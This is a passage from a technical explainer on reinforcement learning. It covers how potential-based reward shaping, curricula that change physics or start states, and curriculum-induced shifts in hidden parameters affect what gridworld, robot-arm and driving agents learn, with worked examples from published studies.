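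0.99 × (−0.38) − (−0.5) ≈ +0.12

On that single step, dying brings about four times as much bonus as making progress, but it brings no advantage over the whole episode. From the halfway cell, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.5 on every route that ends in lava or at the goal. Stepping into lava gives the whole amount at once, while the route to the goal spreads it over many steps. From the start, the total is 1 in both cases. Only the true reward differs between the two outcomes, and it is higher for reaching the goal.

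PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each situation, and makes an action more likely when the result is better than the critic predicted. Early in training, the critic has not learned that the agent will collect 0.5 in bonuses whichever route it takes from the halfway cell. The sudden +0.5 for stepping into the lava is therefore better than predicted, and PPO makes that step more likely. Once the critic predicts the 0.5 accurately, the lava step is no longer better than expected.

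Wiewiora's equivalence gives the same numbers for a Q-learner. Without bonuses, but with starting values equal to Φ, every action in the halfway cell would start at −0.5. Stepping into lava ends the episode at 0, which is 0.5 better, while stepping forward is only 0.12 better.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted the rise in early deaths from this calculation, although they treat the measured death rates as exploratory. The calculation also applies to the shortest-path potential, which increased early deaths too, but by less. One likely reason for the smaller increase is that this potential leads fewer agents up to the lava.

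As a remedy, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava, using the straight-line potential and the wide view. Average success hardly changed, and 56% of early episodes ended in lava, compared with 53% before. The theorem requires lava to keep a potential of zero, so a designer cannot penalize the step into it simply by giving it a low potential. Lowering the potential of the cells beside it further increases the shaping reward for that step.

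### Runs that never learned

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also gave some agents a bonus that was not potential-based. Much like the reward that sent the bicycle round in circles, it rewarded every move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize moves that increased it. No agent learned to reach the goal in the 20 runs with this bonus, ten on each task. When the trained agents always took their preferred action, they looped in almost every episode.

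As with the bicycle, the agent can collect the bonus by going in a loop. Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes six actions and earns a bonus of up to 0.118. Repeated forever, the loop has a discounted return of about 2.0, roughly what an agent gets for reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances but gave no such gain for looping, and most of its runs learned the task. Potential-based form made a large practical difference, even though it did not guarantee fast learning.

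Some agents with a proper potential got stuck as well. On SimpleCrossing with the narrow view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. In those three runs, the agents looped until time ran out in almost every training episode. The other seven runs ended with success rates of at least 94%, and all ten unshaped runs learned the task.

One possible cause of the failed runs was a small reward for doing nothing. An agent that stands still at the start, where the potential is −1, receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 on each step. Over 324 steps this comes to 3.24 without discounting. With discounting, waiting forever would earn 1, the same as the bonuses on any route to the goal, so waiting is never the better policy. But PPO learns from short stretches of experience and rescaled rewards, and in the failed runs the episodes that timed out had more undiscounted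 reward than those that reached the goal.

To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in states that end the episode. The agent now received a small penalty for standing still instead of a small reward. Two of the ten new runs still never learned, and the ten together looped about as often as the original ten, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or that rescaling the rewards may cause the problem, but they tested neither idea.

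### Path dependence under shaping

Shaping is path dependent too. For a Q-learner with a fixed potential, this follows from Wiewiora's result that the shaped agent behaves exactly like an unshaped agent that starts the original task with a different Q-table. Devlin and Kudenko give the standard conditions for Q-values to converge to the optimal ones from any starting table: the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must fall to zero in a suitable way. But real training is finite, and the greedy agent in the two-action example would never meet these conditions however long it trained.

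The effect can be large with networks. In the SimpleCrossing runs, agents with the same potential, view and optimal policies solved either nearly every maze or none, depending on the random seed. Failures were more common with the shortest-path potential than without it, though ten runs per condition are too few to establish by how much.

Path dependence alone therefore does not distinguish curricula from shaping. But a shaping potential shifts the starting values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, whereas an earlier curriculum stage can leave the agent already preferring one action to another.

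## Easier physics and nearer starts in curricula that end on the real task

A preference left over from an earlier stage does no lasting harm if later training can correct it. For an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, theorems give the conditions under which this correction happens, and they cover curricula that change the physics of a task. Curricula that change only where episodes start can need less correction, because in many tasks the best action in a state does not depend on where the episode began.

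### Training wheels in simulation

According to *Shaping in Practice* (2017), a study of a hopping robot, Randløv used a simulated environment with training wheels that gradually converges to the original environment. *Shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits Randløv with first formalising training wheels as a temporary change to the transition probabilities.

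The best policy in an easier source task can be wrong for the target task, so later training may have to correct it. In a small example, an agent can reach a goal in one move over a narrow bridge or in four moves by a detour. The goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the detour returns 0.9³, or about 0.73. In the source task, the air is calm and the bridge returns 1. In the target task, wind blows the agent off the bridge half the time and ends the episode with no reward, so the bridge returns 0.5 on average. The best policy therefore crosses the bridge in the source task but takes the detour in the target task.

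At handover, a well-trained table holds a value of 1 for the bridge and 0.73 for the detour. With a learning rate of 0.1, each windy crossing moves the bridge's value a tenth of the way towards the result, either 1 or 0. After eight crossings the bridge's value averages 0.72, so the agent starts to prefer the detour.

The agent recovers quickly because the bridge's value was too high, so it kept crossing and correcting that value. A value that is too low may never be corrected, as in the earlier two-action example. Suppose crossing the bridge always failed in the source task but always succeeds in the target task. The table then holds 0 for the bridge, and a greedy agent takes the detour forever, although the bridge would return 1. Source physics that make every action easier therefore tend to leave errors that the agent corrects as it acts, but if they make even one good action harder, the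 agent can keep undervaluing that action and never try it.

### Why a Q-table forgets its starting values

The general result comes from the Bellman equation, whose right-hand side can be used to turn one table of Q-values into another. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) explains that repeating this operation makes any table converge to the optimal Q-values at a geometric rate. The old values enter only through the term γ max Q(s', a'), and the error in a maximum is no larger than the largest error among the values compared. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 rounds and below 0.1 after 44. This holds whether the first table contained zeros, random numbers or the results of a curriculum.

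Q-learning cannot carry out the operation exactly because it doesn't have the transition probabilities. It works from one sampled move at a time, so it needs the two conditions that Devlin and Kudenko give. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rates must fall in a suitable way. The greedy agent that never returns to the bridge violates the first condition.

"Suitable" means that, for each entry in the table, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not. If the rates add up to too little, the agent cannot fully unlearn its old values. Suppose the rates for the bridge after handover are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. About 58% of the old value remains however often the agent crosses. Its final estimate averages 0.79, above the detour's 0.73, so the preference from the source task can become permanent. The condition on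 the squares lets chance results average out. A constant rate of 0.1 does not meet this condition, so the estimate keeps moving around 0.5, and a lucky run of crossings can push it back above 0.73.

A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both requirements and makes the estimate an average of all results so far. But if the agent has already crossed 1,000 times in calm air, it needs about 1,180 windy crossings before the average drops below 0.73, compared with eight at the constant rate. The theorem guarantees that the source task's influence eventually disappears, but how long this takes depends partly on whether the designer restarts the learning-rate schedule at handover.

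### Physics that never quite settle

A gradual curriculum may change the physics a little in every episode and never match the real physics exactly. Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002) proved in *ε-MDPs* that Q-learning can still find near-optimal policies when the transition probabilities keep varying within a distance ε of those in a fixed task.

*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) extends this result by letting the reward vary as well and by requiring the variation to stay within its limits only in the long run. The early stages of a curriculum can therefore differ from the target task as much as the designer likes.

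Let ε measure how far the transition probabilities remain from those of the target task in the long run. For each state and action, it adds up the differences over all possible next states, and then takes the worst case. Let δ be the largest remaining difference in the expected reward for an action, and R the largest reward. From any starting table, and under the usual conditions on learning rates, Q-learning ends up within

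κ = 4 / (1 − γ) × [εγR / (1 − γ)² + δ / (1 − γ)]

of the optimal Q-values of the target task. If the physics converge to the real physics, ε and δ are both zero in the long run, so κ is zero and the agent learns the correct values. The result therefore covers training wheels that fade out gradually, even if some trace of them is present in every episode.

The bound is much less useful when the variation persists. Suppose a permanent disturbance in training on the four-by-four grid sends one move in 200 in a wrong direction, so ε is 0.01. Csáji and Monostori write the reward as a function of state and action, so the disturbance also lowers the expected reward for moving into the goal, and δ is 0.005. The formula gives κ = 38, although no return on this grid can exceed 1. To be sure that the agent still prefers north to west in the start cell, where the two values differ by about 0.06, a designer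 would have to reduce the disturbance to about four moves in a million.

The formula has to hold for the worst possible task, and the grid is far from that. One wrong move in 200 lowers the value of the start cell by less than 0.01. A small remaining difference in the physics will often be harmless, but the theorem guarantees this for a particular task only if the difference is tiny.

A learner that alternates between two tasks also does not necessarily settle on a compromise between them. Csáji and Monostori give an example with two update rules. One moves any number to the opposite side of 1, at nine-tenths of its previous distance, and the other does the same around −1. Starting from 0 and applying the rules in turn gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15 and so on, with swings that grow towards 19 in each direction. When they simulated small, noisy steps towards the same two points, the estimates stayed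 close to them. A curriculum that eventually stays on the target task avoids this problem.

Designers often cannot change a physical robot's physics gradually, so *Shaping in Practice* recommends using a few separate stages. The paper's hopping robot learned with part of its weight removed. Its learner adjusted a few settings by trial and error, so the theorems about Q-tables don't apply. Each stage had to end with settings from which small changes would still reveal how to improve in the next stage. The best settings in the easiest environment, 22.5 and 32.6 degrees, barely met this condition for the original environment. Using an intermediate weight solved the problem, but *Shaping in Practice* warns that the best settings from one stage are not guaranteed to meet the condition for the next.

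*Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (2020) groups similar states and builds an altered task in which each action leads to a random member of the next group. If the grouping is accurate enough, the best policy for the altered task also does well on the original, so training doesn't have to switch to the original task. However, the method changes the reward as well as the physics, so it lacks the simple appeal of a curriculum that leaves the reward alone.

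Some current training varies the physics, so there is no single setting to converge to. When training bicycle controllers to follow waypoints, *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the friction coefficient from between 0.6 and 1.6 and the motor strength from between 85% and 105% of its normal value, and shifts the starting position by up to 10 centimetres. Friction is a hidden parameter unless the agent can infer it from its observations.

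### The ring on the peg

Varying the bicycle's starting position, by contrast, leaves the physics of the episode unchanged. Florensa and colleagues' reverse curriculum also changes only the start. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm with seven joints has to place a ring (a square disc with a hole in the middle) over a tight-fitting peg 15 centimetres tall. The task is complete when the ring is within 3 centimetres of the bottom of the peg. Target episodes start from any feasible arm position that puts the ring within 40 centimetres of the bottom.

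An untrained arm rewarded only for completing the task almost never succeeds from a distant start. *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* (Florensa, 2017) shows that the obvious remedy, penalizing the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, taught the arm to smash the ring against the peg. The arm never learned to lift the ring over the top.

The penalty seems to have kept the arm from learning the task, but it may not have changed the best policy. Suppose that the penalty at each step is the distance in centimetres, and that the ring is beside the peg, 5 centimetres from the goal. The arm has to increase the distance to about 16 centimetres to get the ring over the top, so every small movement upward increases the penalty. But leaving the ring there gives a total penalty of 2,500 over a 500-step episode. Lifting it over in, say, 50 steps would give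 a total of at most 800, because the episode ends when the ring reaches the goal. On these figures, the best policy under the penalty still puts the ring on the peg.

Florensa and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the distance guiding the policy towards a "suboptimal local optimum". A potential based on the same distance would be provably safe, but its immediate bonuses would also reward pushing the ring towards the side of the peg. When they added the distance penalty to their curriculum, performance hardly changed on the ring task but fell considerably on a second task, in which the arm had to insert a key into a keyhole and turn it.

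Their curriculum begins with the ring already at the bottom of the peg. The program finds new starts by taking random walks of up to 50 steps, and it keeps starts from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. At each iteration, it mixes 200 new starts with 100 old ones so that the policy does not forget what it has learned.

Florensa and colleagues tested the policies on starts from the target distribution, using five random seeds for each method. Policies trained on that distribution from the beginning reached the goal about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% on the key task, and only from starts very close to the goal. The ring was already on the peg in 5,660 (14%) of the 39,530 test starts for the ring task, so the ring policies had learned little more than to push it down. Policies trained with the curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant starts.

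The method needs a simulator that can place the arm in any position, and a task in which random movements can lead away from the goal and back. It would not suit a task with many irreversible steps. For example, random movements starting from an assembled glass vase will not produce fragments that an arm could practise assembling into the vase.

### Why the best action does not depend on the start

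The reverse curriculum keeps dropping starts the policy has mastered, except those it replays, so the starts it trains on may never match the target distribution. This mismatch usually cannot change which actions are best, because the Bellman equation contains the transition probabilities and the reward but not the start distribution. Changing the physics in the last stage could, because the physics determines the transition probabilities.

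When a training episode starts in state s with probability p(s), a policy's training score is the sum of p(s)V(s) over all starts. If the agent can observe the full state and its policy class is unrestricted, one policy can achieve the highest possible value, V*(s), from every state. The highest possible training score is therefore the sum of p(s)V*(s). A policy with that score must have V(s) = V*(s) wherever p(s) is above zero, because no start can exceed its V*(s) to make up for a shortfall from another. The same policy is then optimal for any target distribution over those starts.

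The argument says nothing about starts where p(s) is zero, which is why "always go east" could fail from the corner.

Time limits also matter, because the best action can depend on how much time is left. An agent that reaches some position at step 490 of a 500-step episode has ten steps left, so a risky shortcut may be its best choice. If a curriculum starts an episode in the same position, the agent has 500 steps and may do better on a slower, safer route. The argument therefore holds only if the agent can observe the time left.

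### One action for near and far starts

The assumption that the policy class is unrestricted is often the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an agent must choose the same action, x or y, from both near and far starts, perhaps because its network cannot distinguish them. Action x returns 1.0 from a near start and 0.2 from a far one, while action y returns 0.6 from both.

| | Near start | Far start | Training, 80% near | Target, all far |
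|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Action y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| x if near, y if far | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

With 80% near starts, the agent learns x, which is the worse action on the target distribution. As in the two-corner example, only the proportions of starts differ. An agent that could tell near from far would learn the policy in the last row, which is optimal for any proportions. The restricted agent, which can't tell them apart, should switch from x to y when the share of near starts falls below one half. A curriculum that stops at 60% therefore ends with the wrong action, however long it trains there, while one that ends on the target task at least gives the agent the right objective.

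A Q-learner with a single table entry for several states has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* shows that such a learner can converge to the solution of a Bellman equation whose rewards and transitions are averaged over the experience in each group of states that share an entry. If near and far starts share an entry, the Q-value of x converges to 0.84 under the training distribution and 0.20 under the target distribution, because the two distributions give different averages.

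Large networks are less restricted, but they may still generalise too broadly early in training. In a maze experiment, Florensa and colleagues found that some policies trained on uniformly distributed starts learned to reach the goal from only one side. The first few successes in a batch tended to come from the same side, so the algorithm updated the policy to move in that direction from everywhere. The curriculum helped because its first starts were spread more evenly around the goal. Parameter sharing, which makes the proportions of starts matter, can therefore also make plain training on the target distribution fail.

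### How much the difference in starts can cost

Training rarely reaches an exact optimum, and a small shortfall on the training distribution can be larger on the target. In the near-and-far example, where each episode involves one decision, far starts have a weight of 0.2 in the training distribution and 1 in the target, which is 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as much. A policy's shortfall on the target is therefore at most five times its shortfall in training.

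Action x reaches this limit. Its training score of 0.84 is 0.08 below the 0.92 that an unrestricted policy could achieve. All of that shortfall comes from far starts, so on the target it becomes 5 × 0.08 = 0.40, the difference between 0.6 and 0.2. Longer training can reduce the 0.08 towards zero for an unrestricted learner, but not for the restricted one.

When episodes involve many decisions, a comparison of start distributions is not enough, because the policy must also act well in the states it visits later. Agarwal and colleagues, in their theory of policy gradient methods, use a quantity called the distribution mismatch coefficient:

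C = max d(s) / p(s)

Here d(s) is the share of its discounted time that an optimal policy spends in state s when episodes start from the target distribution, and p(s) is again the probability that training starts there. The maximum is over all states. The coefficient bounds how far a policy π can fall short of an optimal policy π* on the target task:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C / (1 − γ) × E[max Q(s, a) − V(s)]

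The expectation is over training starts, and Q and V are the value functions of π. The bracketed expression is the most that π could gain in state s by changing only its next action. If no such change would help from any training start, and C is finite, π is optimal on the target task.

On the four-by-four grid, an optimal policy spends a tenth of its discounted time in the start cell and less in each later cell on its route. If training episodes start equally often in each of the 15 cells other than the goal, C is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The goal can be left out because no action matters there. If all episodes start just west of the goal, C is infinite because p is zero in the bottom-left corner, and the bound does not rule out "always go east".

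C is also infinite if every training episode starts in the bottom-left corner, as in the target task, because p is then zero in the later cells of the route. The training objective is exactly right, but an agent that never gets near the goal can't learn what to do there. Widening the range of starts can therefore improve the guarantee, even though it moves the training distribution away from the target. Florensa and colleagues cite a proof by Kakade and Langford that a well-chosen start distribution can improve final performance from the original starts.

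*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies bounds of this kind to a sequence of environments. In its hunting task, the agent first lives among plenty of deer that walk towards it, so almost any behaviour brings food. The environment becomes harder as the agent eats the easy deer, and the analysis treats each change as a new start distribution for the policy learned so far. It assumes that successive environments are similar and that the last one is the same as the test environment, so training ends on the real task. Under these assumptions, the sequence can make learning easier.

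### A curriculum as a choice of starting values

When a table-based agent moves from the curriculum to the target task, it carries over its Q-values and perhaps some reduced learning rates. Two agents with the same values, rates and way of exploring will learn the same way from then on, even if one trained on a curriculum and the other received its table from a designer. For such an agent, a curriculum is a way to compute starting values for the target task.

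By Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential also sets a Q-learner's starting values, but without favouring any action. A designer who trusts the state values learned in the source task, but not the choice of actions, can transfer only the values by using them as a potential, Φ(s) = V(s), in the target task.

This would correct the greedy agent that learned in its source task that the bridge always fails. Its Q-table holds 0 for the bridge and 0.73 for the detour, so with that table it never tries the bridge again. Using the state's value of 0.73 as a potential is equivalent to starting both actions at 0.73. If the agent breaks ties at random, it soon tries the bridge, finds that it returns 1, and keeps using it. But the agent also discards correct preferences and has to relearn them, although the bonuses for reaching more valuable states help.

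Svetlik and colleagues (2017) used this form of transfer in automatically generated curricula, passing the values learned on source tasks to later tasks through potential-based shaping. Several source tasks can contribute to one target task because a sum of potentials is also a potential. The shaping theorem's guarantee still holds for the target task, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

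*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) adds a further safeguard, a second learner that trains on the original reward. The method arranges several models of a task from simplest to most detailed and uses the values from each model to shape the reward in the next. The first learner chooses the actions and learns from the shaped reward, while the second learns from the same actions with the original reward. The second learner converges to the optimal policy for the original reward as long as the first keeps exploring and the learning algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose. A poor simpler model can still waste much of the agent's time by sending it to the wrong places, but the second learner's final values contain no bonus from that model.

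## Fruit, ice and coloured boxes

When an agent can observe everything that matters, the best action in a state does not depend on how often training visits that state. But if something relevant is hidden, the agent has to rely on how likely each possibility is, and a curriculum can change those probabilities without changing the reward function. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) built a small game in which this change can reverse the optimal policy.

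The agent moves through up to eight rooms and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one of them is the right fruit for that level, and the agent can't see which. The reward for eating the right fruit is 3 if it is the apple and 10 if it is the banana. The wrong fruit gives no reward, and eating either one ends the episode. In the target task, the apple is right in 70% of levels.

An agent that always eats the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 per completed level on average, and one that always eats the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The optimal policy is to eat the banana, even though it is usually the wrong fruit. Now suppose a curriculum selects levels in which the apple is right 90% of the time.

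| Levels where the apple is right | Always eat the apple | Always eat the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (target) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% (10 in 13) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% (curriculum) | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Under this curriculum the apple is the better choice, so a successful learner's policy earns 2.1 on the target instead of 3.0. The break-even point is 10/13, so a shift of about seven percentage points is enough to reverse the optimal policy.

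The reverse curriculum avoided this problem because one policy could be optimal from every start. Here no policy can be optimal in every level, because it would have to eat the apple in some levels and the banana in others that look identical. An agent that could see which fruit was right would earn 5.1 on the target, and its policy would be optimal for any mixture of levels.

### When the shift is harmless

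Jiang and colleagues call the change in the odds curriculum-induced covariate shift. To find out when it does harm, let θ be the hidden parameter (here, which fruit is right) and h the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The value of following a policy π from that point is an average over the possible values of θ:

V(π | h) = Σ P(θ | h) V(π | h, θ)

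Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(θ | h) = μ(θ) L(h | θ) / Σ μ(θ') L(h | θ')

Here μ(θ) is how often θ occurs in the target task, and L(h | θ) is the probability of the observations in h, given θ and the agent's actions. A curriculum replaces μ with a training distribution p. It does not change L(h | θ) or V(π | h, θ), because both take θ as given. Replacing μ can therefore affect the policy's value only through Bayes' rule.

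Suppose the history rules out every value of θ except θ*. All the other terms in the denominator are then zero, so the fraction becomes μ(θ*) L(h | θ*) divided by itself, which is 1. The same happens with p in place of μ, unless p(θ*) is zero, in which case training never produces that history. The shift is therefore harmless if the history determines the parameter and the curriculum covers every case that occurs in the target task.

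In the fruit game, a sign in the corridor that always pointed to the right fruit would meet the first condition. The agent could then train on 90% apple levels and still learn to eat the banana when the sign pointed to it. If the curriculum contained only apple levels, the agent would never see the sign point to the banana, so its training wouldn't determine what it did when that happened on the target.

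The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the sign is right only 80% of the time and points to the banana. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the apple is right is 37% on the target and 69% under the curriculum. Both are below the break-even point of 77%, so the agent should eat the banana either way. When the sign points to the apple, the probabilities are 90% and 97%, so the apple is the better choice in both cases. The shift still distorts the agent's estimates, but not enough to change its choice.

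Jiang and colleagues note that curricula over goals avoid the problem when the agent observes its goal. The method of Pfammatter and colleagues meets this condition because its policy receives the current goal as an input. But a robot often can't observe friction, so a curriculum that makes slippery floors rare can change how fast the robot should walk.

### A curriculum that chases the agent's mistakes

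Jiang and colleagues tested the fruit game with Robust Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a program that builds the curriculum automatically. PLR stores levels on which the agent's regret seems high, where regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's return. It also runs the agent on new levels from the target distribution, but only to estimate regret. The agent learns solely from the stored levels, so there is no handover.

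This rule makes the share of apple levels unstable. An agent that eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so PLR favours apple levels. Once apple levels make up more than 77% of training, the agent does better by switching to the apple. Its regret is then 10 on banana levels and 0 on apple levels, so PLR favours banana levels.

If the two stopped changing, apple levels would make up exactly the break-even share of the mixture, where training gives the agent no reason to prefer either fruit. The agent would have to eat the apple 3 times in 13 to make its regret the same on both kinds of level. That policy earns about 2.8 on the target, short of 3.0.

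In the experiment, the share of apple levels swung widely without settling over ten runs of 200 million steps, and the agents never learned to eat the banana consistently. Random sampling from the target distribution did better than PLR, but its return levelled off at about 1.0. Random sampling gives the agent the right objective, but the route to the fruit is hard to learn. The agent has to kick locked doors until they open, within 250 steps, and kicking a stone wall by mistake can kill it.

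The simplest repair is to stop the curriculum from choosing the hidden parameter. PLR still chooses the rooms, but a random draw with the true 70% probability decides which fruit is right. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. With it, the curriculum moved on to longer and longer levels, and the agents solved more rooms in testing than with either of the other methods. Eventually they ate the banana every time they solved a level. Only the draw of the fruit differed from ordinary PLR, which suggests that the shift in the hidden parameter caused the failure.

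Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the apple as the correct choice in 50% and 30% of target levels. The shift did less harm the further that share was below 77%, because the curriculum had to distort the odds more to make the apple the better choice on average.

### Black ice

Naive grounding limits useful practice when the hidden parameter affects more than the final reward. A self-driving car, for example, may need practice on black ice, which is rare and hard to see. A curriculum with a lot of ice may teach the car to drive slowly in all weather, but one that matches the true frequency of ice gives it little practice at handling a skid.

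Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), the other repair that Jiang and colleagues propose, lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns on them. They tested it in a racing simulator where any tile of the track may have black ice. The car cannot accelerate or brake on an icy tile, and the ice does not show in the image the agent receives. Each track's ice rate is drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, so on average one tile in 16 is icy.

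At every step, SAMPLR estimates how much ice lies ahead as if the track came from the target task. After the car has crossed n icy tiles and m clear ones, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + n, 15 + m), with an average of (1 + n) / (16 + n + m). If five of the first ten tiles are icy, for example, the average is 6/26, or 23%. This is the right estimate even if the curriculum put ice on 60% of the track, because such tracks are so rare in the target task.

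A second simulator then copies the car's exact position and speed and redraws the ice on the unvisited tiles at the estimated rate. The agent chooses its action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state. The agent learns from this transition instead of the one on the curriculum's track. The curriculum still decides which histories come up often, but what follows each history matches the target task.

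The proof that this keeps the optimum resembles the argument about start states. A policy that can use its whole history can choose its action after each history separately, so making some histories more common does not change which action is best after any of them. The guarantee covers only histories that occur in training, and it assumes that the learner finds the best policy and that the policy can use the history. Jiang and colleagues' driving network takes in one image at a time and has no memory, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it, and the case for SAMPLR in this task rests on the test results.

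The tests used Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

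Ordinary PLR scored lowest on the true distribution, but its gap to random sampling is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two averages (standard errors of 21 and 23). It scored 75 below PLR with naive grounding, which is a much clearer difference. That comparison is also fairer, because the two methods differ only in how they set the ice.

PLR gave its agents less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that PLR favoured clear tracks because they allow higher returns, which leaves more room for regret. A designer who expected a curriculum to concentrate on difficult conditions would have corrected the ice rate in the wrong direction.

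The two repairs did equally well on the true distribution, but SAMPLR did better when ice was common, most clearly at 40% and 60% (p < 0.001). It exposed its agents to more ice during training without making them too cautious for ordinary tracks.

Both repairs require the designer to know which parameters are hidden and how often each value occurs in the target task. The designer can estimate these frequencies from samples, but any bias in the estimate carries over to the policy. SAMPLR also needs either a simulator that it can reset to any state or an accurate learned model of the environment, as well as a way to compute the odds from the history. Each of its training runs took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods.

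### A painted box

In the fruit game, the parameter is already hidden in the target task. A curriculum can also hide a fact that the target task reveals. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto goals.

A hidden variable takes a new random value at every step, good with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 3/4. Pushing the box onto the goal gives the agent a reward of 10 if the variable is good and -10 if it is bad. Every other action gives -0.1. The box is yellow when the variable is good and blue when it is bad, so the agent can move the box next to the goal, wait until it turns yellow and push. The wait averages three steps, which reduces the total reward by 0.3.

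Suppose that a curriculum tries to make the task easier by fixing the colour to yellow. The hidden variable continues to change as before, and it still determines the reward. Pushing the yellow box now pays

1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−10) = −5

on average, and the agent learns never to push. (If a push ends the episode, this is the better choice only while fewer than 50 steps remain, because waiting costs 0.1 a step.) On the target task, the same agent stands beside a yellow box worth 10 and leaves it there.

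The curriculum broke the connection between the hidden variable and its only visible sign, the box's colour, without changing the reward rule or the variable's frequency. A designer who checked the target task for hidden parameters would have found no problem, because colour reveals the variable perfectly in that task. The harm also depends on what the reward responds to. If the game rewarded pushing any yellow box, fixing the colour to yellow would make the task easier and leave the agent's policy correct.

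### A test for safe edits

Li and colleagues give a test for whether a curriculum can safely edit a variable. It uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. For each proposed edit, the designer adds a marker with an arrow into the edited variable. The edit is safe for a given action if the marker is independent of all the rewards that the action can affect, once one knows the action and what the agent observed before taking it. In symbols,

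marker ⊥ later rewards | action, observations

In other words, once someone knows what the agent saw and did, learning that the variable was edited must not help them predict the agent's reward. The designer can check this from the arrows without knowing any probabilities.

Editing the starting positions in Sokoban passes. Once the agent sees where it and the box are and what colour the box has, it makes no difference how they got there. Editing the colour fails because of the path

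marker → colour ← hidden variable → reward

The marker and the hidden variable are unrelated until one observes the colour, which both affect. After that, knowing one helps to predict the other. If the box is yellow and nobody has edited it, the hidden variable must be good and a push gives a reward of 10. If somebody has painted it yellow, a push gives an average reward of −5.

If an edit passes the test for some action, the optimal choice of that action is the same in the source and target tasks for any observations that can occur under the optimal policies of both. Passing is sufficient for this but not necessary. Fixing the colour to blue also fails the test, although an agent next to the goal should not push a blue box in either task.

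Li and colleagues add that every state variable is safe to edit when the agent can observe everything that directly determines its reward. This is true for actions that come after the edited variable, but not always for earlier ones. In the bridge example, an agent that observes everything should still take the detour on the windy target and cross the bridge in calm air. The test handles this case correctly because the wind affects what happens after the agent decides to cross, so the edit carries information about the reward.

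Edits that are safe on their own can also fail in combination. In an example with two successive actions, Li and colleagues use one source task to teach the right first action and another to teach the right second one. By their equations, the best policy on the target returns 0.95. The agent's policy returns 0.55 after the first source task and 0.50 after the second. Training on each task overwrites what the agent learned from the other, so alternating between them never helps.

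Their solution begins with edits that are safe for the last action, then for the last two, and so on backwards, so that each stage keeps all the correct choices of the stage before. In Sokoban, the box starts close to the goal and then further away in later stages, much as in the reverse curriculum. The final policy is optimal on the target if the last source task is safe for every action and the curriculum has covered every observation that an optimal policy encounters on the target. In theory, the agent then needs no training on the target itself.

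The causal diagram can be hard to draw in practice. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a designer may not know the diagram or may get it wrong. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the agent's experience to estimate how far the causal models of two tasks differ, and paces the curriculum accordingly. This avoids the need for a diagram but does not guarantee that the best action stays the same. In the fruit game, changing the share of apple levels from 70% to 80% reverses the optimal policy, but the much larger change from 70% to 20% does not.

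### What the agents had seen before the test

Li and colleagues ran four existing programs that generate curricula, including PLR, with and without a filter that removed unsafe edits, using five runs per condition. In Sokoban, the agents received images, and the programs could move the agent, move the box or fix its colour. Without the filter, the agents failed to learn the target task and did worse than agents trained on it directly. With the filter, they learned the task and did better than the directly trained agents. In recordings accompanying the paper, an agent from an unfiltered curriculum avoids pushing the box, while one from a filtered curriculum pushes the yellow box onto the goal.

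The same pattern appeared in a maze where a goal flickers between red and green. At first the colour does not predict the reward, and stepping on the goal gives 1 only one time in five and −1 otherwise. Pressing a button turns the goal green and makes the reward of 1 reliable. When the curriculum could set the goal's colour, the agents did not learn to press the button before going to the goal. A version with continuous movement gave similar results.

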